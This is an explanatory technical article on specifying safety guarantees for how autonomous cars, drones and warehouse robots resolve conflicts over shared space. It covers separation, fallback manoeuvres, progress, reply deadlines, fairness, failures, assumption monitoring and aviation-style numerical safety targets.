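# Safety guarantees for conflict resolution among autonomous vehicles, drones and robots

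## What conflict resolution is and where it is used

Conflict resolution is the process of deciding which autonomous vehicle, drone or robot goes first when two or more of them would otherwise come too close or claim the same space at once. Engineers call that situation a conflict, and they call any vehicle, drone or robot that chooses its own movements an agent. A conflict becomes an accident only if no agent changes its plan in time.

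In a typical road conflict, two driverless cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, one from the south and one from the east. Each is 70 metres from the middle of the crossing and moves at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. If neither changes speed, they meet in five seconds. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, count 16 points where two vehicles' paths can cross like this at a standard four-way junction.

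Two delivery drones leave different shops for different houses. Their low-altitude routes cross above a park at the same height, and both drones are scheduled to be there at 14:07. Helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters also frequently fly below 500 feet (about 150 metres), according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

Two warehouse robots enter an aisle from opposite ends, and the aisle is wide enough for only one robot. Their sensors stop them before they collide, but neither can go forward, and each waits for the other to leave. Engineers call this state deadlock. To resolve the conflict, one robot still has to back out.

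### The three layers

Aviation splits the work into three layers. Strategic deconfliction removes conflicts between planned movements before they begin. Tactical deconfliction changes speed or path during movement to keep the required separation. Collision avoidance is the last layer, an urgent manoeuvre when separation has already failed or is about to. The scheme comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, which calls the middle layer "separation provision". The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* applies it to small drones. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator. UTM, uncrewed aircraft system traffic management, is the set of digital services through which drone operators share airspace.)

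How early each layer acts before contact depends on the design, and above all on the speed of the services and their data links. SkyGrid's *Automated Flight Rules*, a vendor's concept for air taxis, puts tactical action tens of seconds to several minutes before a potential conflict. SkyGrid's *AAM Deconfliction* gives the last-resort escape manoeuvre a horizon of seconds, though the tactical planner in the work it describes also covers that range. These are one company's design figures, not regulatory limits, but they give the right order of magnitude.

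| Layer | When it acts in the air | What happens to the two delivery drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic deconfliction | Normally before take-off | One operator moves its flight by two minutes, so the drones never reach the park together |
| Tactical deconfliction | Tens of seconds to several minutes before a potential conflict | Wind has delayed the earlier drone, so the later one slows down |
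| Collision avoidance | Seconds before contact | One drone climbs sharply |

The top two rows overlap slightly. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* places the strategic layer mostly before departure but also allows it en route if enough time remains to plan.

Cars have much less time. Suppose both cars can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, and the edge of the crossing is 7 metres from its middle. Stopping takes 14 metres, so a car must begin to brake within 3.5 seconds to stay out of the crossing. Any gentler response, such as easing off early to let the other car through, has to happen before that. A system that books a time slot for an approaching car falls between the strategic and tactical layers, because the car is already moving but has not begun to cross. Warehouse robots fit the aviation scheme more neatly, because a planner can decide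 to keep the second robot out of the aisle before that robot sets off.

No layer of conflict resolution can replace the others. According to Unmanned Airspace, deconfliction before the flight cannot by itself resolve a conflict in the air in real time. For example, wind can delay a drone, or a helicopter may arrive whose pilot never shared a plan. A remote service cannot handle everything after take-off either, because its data link may be slow or fail. For that reason, the FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team assigns collision avoidance to the aircraft itself.

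SORA, a method for assessing the risk of a drone operation, uses "tactical mitigation" for measures after take-off that reduce the remaining risk of collision. Unmanned Airspace reports that the European regulator EASA warns against confusing this with ICAO's tactical separation service. The distinction matters to anyone writing a specification for Europe.

### Ways to decide who goes first

The layers fix when to act. They leave open which agent gives way, and designers have four main ways to settle that.

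The most direct method is a central manager, a computer at the crossing that collects messages from the cars and gives each one its turn. Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues describe two versions in *A Survey on Intersection Management of Connected Autonomous Vehicles*. In one, the car proposes an arrival time or speed and the manager accepts or refuses; a refused car slows down and asks again. In the other, the car reports its position and speed and the manager assigns it a time to cross, which avoids the repeated requests and can let more cars through. Because the manager has data from all the cars at once, it can choose the order that keeps total delay low. However, the cars depend on one computer that must answer in time. Zhong and colleagues found no study in their survey that set a deadline for calculating the order of entry, which is a serious omission when two cars could be five seconds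 from contact.

Agents can also agree among themselves by radio. In a protocol called STIP, each car broadcasts its route and its expected arrival and exit times. If two cars claim the same zone at overlapping times, the one due to arrive later slows down and stops short of it. In another design, the first car to collect the data of all the others becomes the leader and schedules everyone, which Khayatian and colleagues consider very similar to having a central manager. These methods are attractive mainly because they need no roadside equipment. But they work only between agents that use the same protocol, and each proposal in the survey had its own, with different messages and message sizes. In the FAA-NASA model for drones, an operator whose plan overlaps another's can start an automated negotiation through the network of traffic service suppliers.

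Agents can follow fixed priority rules without exchanging messages. When two cars reach an all-way stop together in a country where traffic drives on the right, the car on the right goes first. Under current US rules, small drones yield to all other aircraft. Such rules are easy to check because a designer can work out in advance which agent must yield. They fail when that agent cannot detect the other one or cannot get out of its way.

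A pending American rule shows how much that matters. In August 2025 the FAA proposed that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should, under certain circumstances, yield to drones flying beyond their operator's sight. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. GAO reports that an association of hang glider and paraglider pilots told the FAA in 2022 that its members cannot give way to drones, which are hard to see, faster and more manoeuvrable. The FAA itself had raised a similar difficulty with an advisory committee's earlier version of the idea. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

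The remaining option is for each agent to react to what it sees. This works with pedestrians, cyclists, human drivers and anything else that sends no messages, so every system that shares space with the public needs some of it. Sensors show where another agent is and how it is moving, but not what it will do next, which has to be guessed. Two agents can make the same wrong guess about each other, and then both wait or both go. People also make this mistake, and Zhong and colleagues cite a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 in which a false assumption about someone else's actions caused 8.4% of the crashes at intersections.

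Working systems mix these methods. For example, a central manager still needs a priority rule, and most intersection research uses first come, first served. This rule is fair in one sense, but without exceptions it makes an ambulance wait for every car ahead of it.

### How agents detect each other

Driverless cars rely mainly on onboard cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Drones can carry cameras or microphones, and their operators can add radar on the ground. All three can detect aircraft that transmit nothing. Industry and researchers told GAO that cameras confuse aircraft with birds and work less well in cloud, and that microphones pick up wind and highway noise. Ground radar works day and night, but it can have a short range and is hard to move.

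Most drones that fly out of their operator's sight in the United States rely on ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast) to detect crewed aircraft. An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its GPS position, altitude and velocity at least once a second to any ADS-B In receiver in range. Radar updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds. One drone company told GAO that its drones detect aircraft with ADS-B Out a few miles away, early enough to change course.

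However, US rules bar most small drones from transmitting ADS-B without special permission, partly because large numbers of drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. A drone can therefore detect a helicopter by ADS-B, but the helicopter's pilot cannot detect the drone that way, and the two delivery drones above the park cannot detect each other. A drone can also miss crewed aircraft, because gliders, balloons, and some crop dusters and helicopters may fly without a transmitter, and hills block the signal at low altitude.

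Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest arrangement today is ADS-B plus a second kind of sensor. A drone company objected that the extra equipment would make the drone heavier, which would make a collision worse. This objection has some merit for sensors on the drone, but it doesn't apply to a camera or radar on the ground.

Remote ID makes each drone broadcast its position over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth so that police and other authorities can detect it and find its operator. It was not designed to keep drones apart. One research group studied whether pilots of crewed aircraft could use it to avoid drones, and found that range varied greatly between beacons. Some gave a pilot enough warning, but others met the FAA's standard with only a fraction of that range, so a designer cannot base a separation guarantee on the signal.

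Cars can use vehicle radio to exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. Zhong and colleagues distinguish connected vehicles, which have such a radio, from automated vehicles, which drive themselves. A car can be one without the other, but the intersection managers in their survey mostly require cars that are both. The radio's main advantage over a camera is that a message can include the car's planned exit and the time it is expected to clear the crossing. Shared flight plans provide the same kind of information for drones.

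### Written and learned policies

Whichever method a designer chooses, each agent needs a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An engineer can write one by hand, such as a rule to brake if a car on the right will reach the crossing first, or training can produce one. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the policy to increase the total. A policy π maps an observation o to an action a, and training looks for the π with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way while they act in the same environment. This is harder than training one agent because each agent's surroundings include the others,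 whose policies also keep changing.

A reward that penalizes collisions discourages them but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a designer gives each car 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 0.01 points for every second of waiting and 100 points for a collision. One collision in a million crossings then lowers the average score by 0.0001 points per crossing, the same as a hundredth of a second of waiting. A policy with that collision rate therefore scores higher than one with no collisions if it saves each car slightly more than a hundredth of a second.

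### Who coordinates today

Coordination is easiest where one organisation runs all the agents. In an automated warehouse, the robots usually belong to one fleet under one control system, which assigns their tasks and tracks their positions. That system can then plan the movements of the two robots in the aisle together.

Drone delivery companies around Dallas already use traffic management services to coordinate their flights strategically with one another, and the industry there has committed to a common technical standard. Elsewhere in the United States, flights beyond the operator's sight mostly depend on individual FAA waivers. The agency had approved more than 1,000 by December 2025, and most rely on ADS-B In to detect other aircraft. After detection, some drones steer away automatically, while others need an operator to steer them.

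There is still no two-way exchange between drones and crewed aircraft. The FAA wants one, but GAO found in February 2026 that the agency had not set out specific actions, such as clear roles or technical milestones, to achieve it. Collisions have been rare so far. US accident investigators opened 37 drone investigations between 2006 and October 2024 and attributed five to a mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft. Those figures come from years with far less drone delivery than operators now plan, so they provide little evidence about the risk in denser traffic.

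Robotaxis from different companies appear to perceive each other but not to communicate. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, reports that each car decides from its own sensors and software and cannot communicate or coordinate with another brand's cars. It describes a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, in October 2026. The article cites none of the three companies on whether their cars can communicate, and the standoff alone does not prove that they can't, since cars with a radio link can deadlock too. Still, the cars seemed to lack a shared way to negotiate. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room, and the street stayed blocked. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, suggests that one reason for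 such scenes is that developers trained these cars to handle the erratic behaviour of human drivers, while other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

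## The guarantees to write into the specification

A usable specification needs six guarantees: separation, a fallback manoeuvre that is always available, progress, an answer before a deadline, a limit on unfairness, and safe behaviour when an agent leaves, fails or never took part. A rule against collisions is not enough, since the cars in the Austin standoff would have met it even though none of them got through. All six guarantees depend on assumptions about brakes, messages and other agents, so the specification should include those assumptions too.

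### Separation

No two agents may occupy the same space at the same time. To write this formally, draw a circle around each agent (a sphere for aircraft) that is large enough to contain it. If pᵢ(t) is the position of agent i at time t and rᵢ is the radius of its circle, separation means that

|pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)| > rᵢ + rⱼ for every pair of agents i and j, at every time t.

Designers enlarge the radii to allow for errors in position. The two cars at the crossing without traffic lights violate the rule after five seconds if neither slows down.

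A planner that compares positions only every 0.2 seconds does not check "every time t". Two drones flying towards each other, each at 20 m/s, close 8 metres between checks, so they can be 4 metres apart at one check and 4 metres past each other at the next.

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) expresses separation as P ⇒ □Q, where □ means "always". If every agent starts with a safe way to stop (P), then no two agents ever overlap (Q). The guarantee needs P because a moving car can be unable to avoid a collision well before it touches anything.

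### A fallback that survives the next decision

A car 30 metres from the edge of a crossing, moving at 15 m/s with brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², needs 15²/(2 × 4) = 28.1 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. If it holds its speed for another 0.2 seconds, it will be 27 metres from the edge and unable to stop before the crossing. It will not have broken the separation rule, but it will then depend on everyone else to keep out of its way.

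The guarantee is that each agent always has a fallback manoeuvre it can complete safely if coordination fails, so every action it takes must leave such a manoeuvre available. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility, meaning that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

The usual way to prove it is to define a safe set, the set of states from which the agent can complete its fallback. For the car, with d the distance to the edge, v the speed and b the braking, the safe set is

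S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2b)}.

A set is forward invariant under a driving rule if a car that starts inside it and follows the rule never leaves it. Braking at b keeps the car inside S, because the distance it uses up equals the reduction in v²/(2b). So the rule can be generous: do anything that leaves the car in S at the next step, and brake at b if nothing else does. (The quantity d − v²/(2b) is a simple barrier function, the kind of number that run-time filters for learned policies keep at or above zero.)

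When there are several agents, each must also leave the others able to carry out their fallbacks safely. In Cai and colleagues' protocol, the fallback is to brake to a full stop, and no car may take an action that would make its own or another car's stop unsafe. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) gives a similar proof for an intersection planner, showing that if a collision-free braking path exists at the start, one still exists after every time step.

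Studt and Schildbach (2026), in *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing*, get the same result without any messages between cars. Each car computes a circle that has room for one more time step at full acceleration and then a full stop. The radius is

R = r + T(v + v⁺)/2 + (v⁺)²/(2b),

where r is the radius of the car, T the length of a time step and v⁺ the highest speed the car can reach by the end of that step. A car can work out its neighbours' circles as well as its own, because all the cars use the same known formula. While two circles are apart, both cars calculate a dividing line halfway between them. Once the circles overlap, each car must keep its fallback on its own side of the last line.

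At every step the car computes one plan towards its destination and one plan to stop, and both must begin with the same action. The proof depends on this because, after the car has carried out the shared action, the rest of the stopping plan is still valid, and standing still at the end fills in the missing last step. The car therefore always has a valid plan to stop, even if it doesn't find a better plan.

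In simulation, 50 cars arriving from four directions crossed an intersection this way without knowing where the others intended to turn. The centres of any two cars stayed at least 1.03 metres apart, and a collision would have required 0.8 metres or less. The cars were small, with a top speed of 3 m/s. The proof also assumes that each car moves exactly as its model predicts and detects every car whose circle could overlap its own. These assumptions fail if a wet patch makes a car slip or a parked lorry blocks its view.

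For drones in wind, designers often have to accept a weaker guarantee. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) limits the probability of a collision instead of excluding it. Exact invariant sets are hard to compute for this problem, so the paper describes an approximation that looks ahead over a long but finite period. An assessor should ask how long that period is, since a fallback that works for 20 seconds may leave the drone with no safe move after 30.

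### Where each kind of vehicle can wait

In the proof by Studt and Schildbach, every fallback ends in an equilibrium, a state the agent can maintain indefinitely. For example, a car stopped on level ground is in equilibrium.

A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. Its fallback is to circle, so the system has to keep the whole circle free. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 71 metres, so one waiting drone takes up a disc more than 140 metres across, before any allowance for wind.

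A multirotor can hover only while its battery lasts. If it has nine minutes of charge and needs three to reach a landing site and land, it can wait at most six minutes, less a reserve, before it must leave with or without permission. The specification should count the route to the landing site and the landing itself as part of the fallback. If five drones are holding for the same pad, their time limits may run out together, and their fallbacks may then conflict.

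Even a stopped car cannot always stay where it is. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes dozens of driverless cars that stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco. Crews had to tow away several that ran out of battery. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be a hazard in an earthquake or a fire.

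The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as an acceptable stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's automation scale rather than level 4, which requires a car to reach a low-risk state without human help. Whichever level applies, "the car stops" is too vague for a specification, which should state where a car may stop and for how long.

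### Progress

Every agent must eventually get its turn. In the same notation, with ◇ for "eventually", the progress guarantee for agent i is

□(i requests the space ⇒ ◇ i enters it).

The two warehouse robots that face each other in the narrow aisle violate it.

Separation does not guarantee progress. If all agents stop forever, they stay separated and keep their fallbacks, so a safety proof alone is little evidence that a protocol is useful, as Cai and colleagues point out. The two guarantees also need different kinds of proof. Collision rules describe unsafe states, such as two robots less than a metre apart, while deadlock and livelock depend on a sequence of responses. In livelock, agents keep moving but get nowhere, like two people who sidestep the same way in a corridor. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) concludes that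 progress needs its own mechanism.

All 50 simulated cars got across using the stopping-circle method, which requires the cost of each car's fallback plan to fall as the car moves. But the required fall is zero once a car has stopped at the end of that plan, so the collision proof would still hold if two cars stopped nose to nose and stayed there.

Cai and colleagues prove progress, but only for sparse traffic. On a grid of streets, cars can deadlock by filling a loop so that each waits for the one ahead. The proof excludes this by requiring N < M − 1, where N is the number of cars on the whole network and M is the number of car-sized cells in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. If the smallest loop has 20 cells, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars, however large the city. The condition is deliberately cautious, and no deadlock occurred in simulations with more cars than it allows.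 On the two city maps, only 36% and 43% of the cars reached their destinations within the 250 time steps of a run. Some of those cars had entered late in the run, so we can't tell from these figures whether the protocol is fast enough for passengers. Warehouse operators, whose robots fill much of the floor, need methods that prevent deadlock at far higher densities.

A guarantee that an agent will "eventually" get its turn is also hard to test. No recording, however long, can prove that the agent would never have got its turn, whereas one photograph can prove that separation failed. A specification should therefore replace "eventually" with a time and a traffic level, for example "within 90 seconds at up to 600 vehicles an hour".

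### An answer before a deadline

An agent that asks for permission must get its answer while it can still use its fallback. For a car, this fixes a last permission point, the place by which permission must have arrived. If τ is the delay between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes take hold, the distance from that point to the crossing is

D = vτ + v²/(2b).

A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 28.1 metres to stop. With a delay of 0.5 seconds it travels another 7.5 metres first. Permission must therefore arrive at least 35.6 metres before the crossing, and a car without permission at that point must begin to brake. The distance changes a good deal with speed, grip and delay:

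| Speed | Braking | Delay | Last permission point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 17.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 35.6 m |
| 15 m/s | 4 m/s² | 1.0 s | 43.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 0.5 s | 63.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 60.0 m |

The car has to ask earlier than that, because the request and the reply take time. *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Khayatian, 2021) set 600 milliseconds as the limit for a normal communication delay in tests with one-tenth-scale model cars. At 15 m/s a car covers 9 metres in that time, so it must send its request at least 44.6 metres before the crossing. The reply must arrive within 0.6 seconds of the request, and the car must treat a missing reply as a refusal.

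A late approval can be as dangerous as no reply. Khayatian notes that many intersection methods don't account for the delay, so a car may be well ahead of its expected position when it receives its instructions. He proposes setting an upper limit on the round-trip time and having every instruction take effect at a fixed time after that limit, so that the car moves the same way whether the reply is fast or slow.

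During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars got some answers too late. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over, some of them blocking intersections. The cars used their fallback, but neither the deadline nor the progress guarantee held.

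A deadline for replies needs to state the load at which it holds, because a test on an ordinary day won't reveal the delays that build up when requests arrive faster than they can be answered. For example, if a support team can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, a new request waits behind 100 others, so a reply takes ten minutes.

### Bounded unfairness

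A progress guarantee with a long time limit still allows a system to favour some agents over others. A fairness bound limits this by capping nᵢ, the number of agents that request entry after agent i but enter before it. The guarantee is nᵢ ≤ K for every agent i, with K written into the specification. First come, first served gives K = 0.

Schedulers that minimise average travel time have no such bound unless someone adds one, because they ignore the order of arrival, as Khayatian and colleagues explain in their survey. Suppose one car waits in a side street while a group of ten cars passes on the main road every 15 seconds. Letting the side-street car go would delay each of the ten by 2 seconds, a total of 20 seconds. Making it wait for the next gap delays it by only 15. A scheduler that calculates delays only one group ahead therefore makes the car wait, and does so again for each new group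 as long as the groups keep coming.

In the protocol of Cai and colleagues, each car keeps a count that goes up by one each time the car cannot move forward and returns to zero when it does. If several cars want the same space, the one with the highest count wins, and identity numbers break ties. In a fixed group of n cars, each other car can beat a waiting car at most once, because the winner restarts from zero while the loser keeps its count. The waiting car therefore loses at most n − 1 times. New arrivals with high counts can raise that limit, and it may not hold at all if a car lies about its count.

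The specification should exclude emergency vehicles from the count by name, because raising K for everyone would also let ordinary traffic push in.

### Agents that leave, fail or never took part

Agents must stay separated even when one of them fails. The formal version begins with a list F of failures that the system must withstand, such as "any one car stops without warning" or "any one car ignores its instructions". Without this list, a claim that the system "tolerates failures" is meaningless. For every failure in F, the agents that still work must keep their separation from one another, and from the failed agent as long as they can physically avoid it.

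The manager should free a reserved space only when a sensor or a message confirms that the car has left. If a car reserves a crossing until 14:07:06 but breaks down in the middle at 14:07:03, a manager that frees the space when the reservation expires sends the next car into the broken one.

A car may also send false data or ignore its instructions. Khayatian calls such a car rogue, and his design uses a separate surveillance system to detect it and warn the other cars. Cars that can stop before the crossing do so, and the rest continue. This is safe only if the manager has already left enough time between crossings for the continuing cars to miss the rogue one. That extra time reduces capacity even when no car is rogue.

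The specification also needs a condition for joining. In the stopping-circle method, a new car may enter only if it has a valid plan and the region it claims doesn't overlap any other car's. A drone that switches on in the middle of a busy route doesn't meet this condition.

Some people who direct traffic, such as police officers, will never be part of a vehicle protocol. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its driverless fleet, 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), partly because the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes harder cases, such as a car that loses sight of the officer or is waved through a red light by someone who is not an officer. The specification has to state whose signals a car must obey and what it does when it is unsure.

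### Safe alone, unsafe together

Two robots move towards each other, each at 2 m/s. Each can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. If each treats the other as a fixed obstacle, then at a gap of 1.5 metres both are inside their own safe sets, with half a metre to spare. But together they need 2 metres to stop, so they collide even if both brake immediately.

Certifying each agent separately does not certify the fleet. In the intersection test of *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a barrier-function filter for a single robot led to a collision between robots. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof that two software agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe together. The proof isn't about vehicles, but the same conclusion applies to them.

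Safety guarantees for pairs of vehicles can combine into a guarantee for the whole group if the rules divide responsibility within each pair. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, does this for cars driving toward each other by requiring a gap at least as long as both stopping distances added together. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, also chose the rules so that a car can consider each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. Adding a rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind could break this, because the car might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

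Recent work on learned policies proves similar results. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that all agents stay safe together for all time if each one starts within its own limits, those limits cover every nearby agent, and all of them use the same kind of controller. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent gets a list of actions it may take, and a certification step checks that every combination of listed actions is safe. When two agents meet at a narrow gap, "go" cannot be on both lists at once, so they need an agreement, called a contract, about which one may go.

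### Writing and monitoring the assumptions

Each guarantee so far has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this result follows", which engineers call an assume-guarantee specification. For example, if the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and replies arrive within 0.6 seconds, then no collision occurs.

An unconditional promise isn't available on a public road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on all sides. It can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it, and the only way never to be in that position is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore fixes what a driver may reasonably assume about others. Above a minimum distance the car may drive as it likes within its physical limits. Below that distance it must brake after a short response time, a rule that *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats in a formal verification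 study. For a car that follows another, the minimum distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, bᵣ is how hard it will then brake at least, and b_f is how hard the front car can brake at most.

With both cars at 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, bᵣ = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s², the distance is 25.7 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 2.8 metres less than the formula assumes, and in the worst case the rear car hits it. Setting a larger b_f makes a collision less likely but lengthens every gap. With no limit on b_f, the rear car must treat a moving car as if it were stationary and keep 39.8 metres away, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally at that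 distance. They want regulators to set these values, which seems right, because a manufacturer that chose its own could weaken the guarantee to make its cars drive more smoothly.

The proof also holds only if other people behave as assumed. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that the constraints apply to all traffic participants, not just the car under assessment. A manufacturer can test the brakes on its own cars but has no control over the brakes on other vehicles.

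Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022) defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values, and on updating them as a situation develops. According to IEEE's working group page, *WG*, standard 2846 leaves out errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Compliance therefore covers only some of the assumptions a designer has to write down.

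While the system operates, it should check each assumption and have a set response when one fails:

| Assumption | What to monitor | Response if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars ahead brake no harder than 8 m/s² | Deceleration of each car ahead, by radar | Lengthen gaps across the fleet |
| The car's own brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests, wheel slip, road temperature | Drive more slowly |
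| Replies arrive within 0.6 s | Time stamps on requests and replies | Treat a late reply as a refusal |
| Sensors detect every agent within range | Distance at which each agent first appears | Slow down where agents appear late |

Monitoring doesn't always help the car that makes the measurement, because it may already be too close by the time its radar registers the car ahead braking at 10 m/s². The record still helps the rest of the fleet by showing how often the assumption fails, and a numerical safety target has to account for that rate.

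### Checklist for an assessor

1. What minimum distance must agents keep, between which points on them, and does the check cover the time between computer steps?
2. What is the fallback for each type of agent, where does it end, and how long can the agent stay there with the battery or fuel it has left?
3. Is there a proof that every permitted action leaves a fallback for the agent and its neighbours? If the proof covers a limited period, what happens after it?
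4. Within how many seconds does every agent get its turn, and up to what traffic density?
5. Where is the last permission point at the highest permitted speed, on the worst permitted surface and with the longest permitted delay?
6. Does every agent treat silence as a refusal, and has the developer tested the deadline at peak load, including a power cut or a network failure?
7. How many later arrivals can overtake a waiting agent, and which vehicles are exempt from that limit?
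8. Which failures must the system withstand, and does a reservation stay in force until something confirms that the space is empty?
9. How does an agent respond to people and vehicles outside the protocol, including a police officer who overrides it?
10. Does the safety argument cover agents in combination, including those from other manufacturers or with older software?
11. For each assumption, who chose the value, what data support it, what monitors it, and what does the agent do when it fails?
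12. Can the developer produce a test in which each assumption fails on purpose, and show what happened next?

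## Setting a numerical safety target and dividing it among layers

The assumptions behind a guarantee will sometimes fail, and a numerical safety target limits how often those failures can lead to harm. The target must specify an event, such as a collision or an injury, and a unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, an encounter or a mile.

### Aviation's target level of safety

Aviation calls such a limit a target level of safety. One applies to aircraft cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where neighbouring flight levels are only 1,000 feet apart. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) gives it as five fatal accidents per billion flight hours (5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour). Technical faults, such as altimeter errors, may account for at most half of these. The rest is mainly for mistakes by pilots and controllers.

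Fatal accidents are too rare for anyone to check this limit by counting them. The airspace around Australia, Papua New Guinea, Nauru and the Solomon Islands had about 1.35 million flight hours at these heights in 2025, and at that rate the limit corresponds to one fatal accident in about 150 years. The agency counts altitude errors, works out how long each aircraft spent at the wrong level, and calculates the chance that another aircraft was there. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026) gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ for 2025, which is within the target. Technical faults made up less than a twentieth of that estimate.

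Between mainland North America and Hawaii, the estimate was 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, which was above the target but down from 15.1 × 10⁻⁹ the year before. Of the 42 altitude errors reported there, 37 arose during handovers between control centres. Drone operators who coordinate through several traffic services will also have handovers, and these need a share of the budget.

### Drones and the SORA air risk classes

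For drones, JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules, sets three limits in its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The limit for mid-air collisions is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour where aircraft mostly keep themselves apart (generally uncontrolled airspace) and 10⁻⁹ where air traffic controllers separate them. The limit for deaths on the ground is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The UK CAA's *Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment (UK SORA)* explains that JARUS chose these figures so that drones pose no more risk to third parties than crewed aviation does. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) brought this version of SORA into European guidance.

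The two collision limits cover only collisions with crewed aircraft. JARUS leaves collisions between drones to a future revision and for now expects operators with many drones to have their own way of keeping those drones apart. The two delivery drones above the park therefore have no numerical target for collisions with each other unless their operators choose one.

An applicant does not have to prove 10⁻⁷ directly. SORA sorts airspace into four air risk classes by how often a drone would meet a crewed aircraft. The UK CAA's *Strategic Mitigation Collision Risk Assessment* describes measures an operator can take before take-off to lower the class, such as restrictions that reduce encounters or exposure time. For a drone flying out of its pilot's sight, the resulting class determines how well the drone must avoid traffic in flight. JARUS's *Tactical Mitigation Collision Risk Assessment* (2019)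 expresses this requirement as a risk ratio, the probability of a collision or near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it.

| Air risk class | Typical airspace | Highest risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-a | Reserved airspace, or close to obstacles where crewed aircraft do not normally fly | None set |
| ARC-b | Uncontrolled, below 500 feet, over countryside | 0.66 |
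| ARC-c | Uncontrolled, below 500 feet, over a town | 0.33 |
| ARC-d | Near a major airport | 0.1 |

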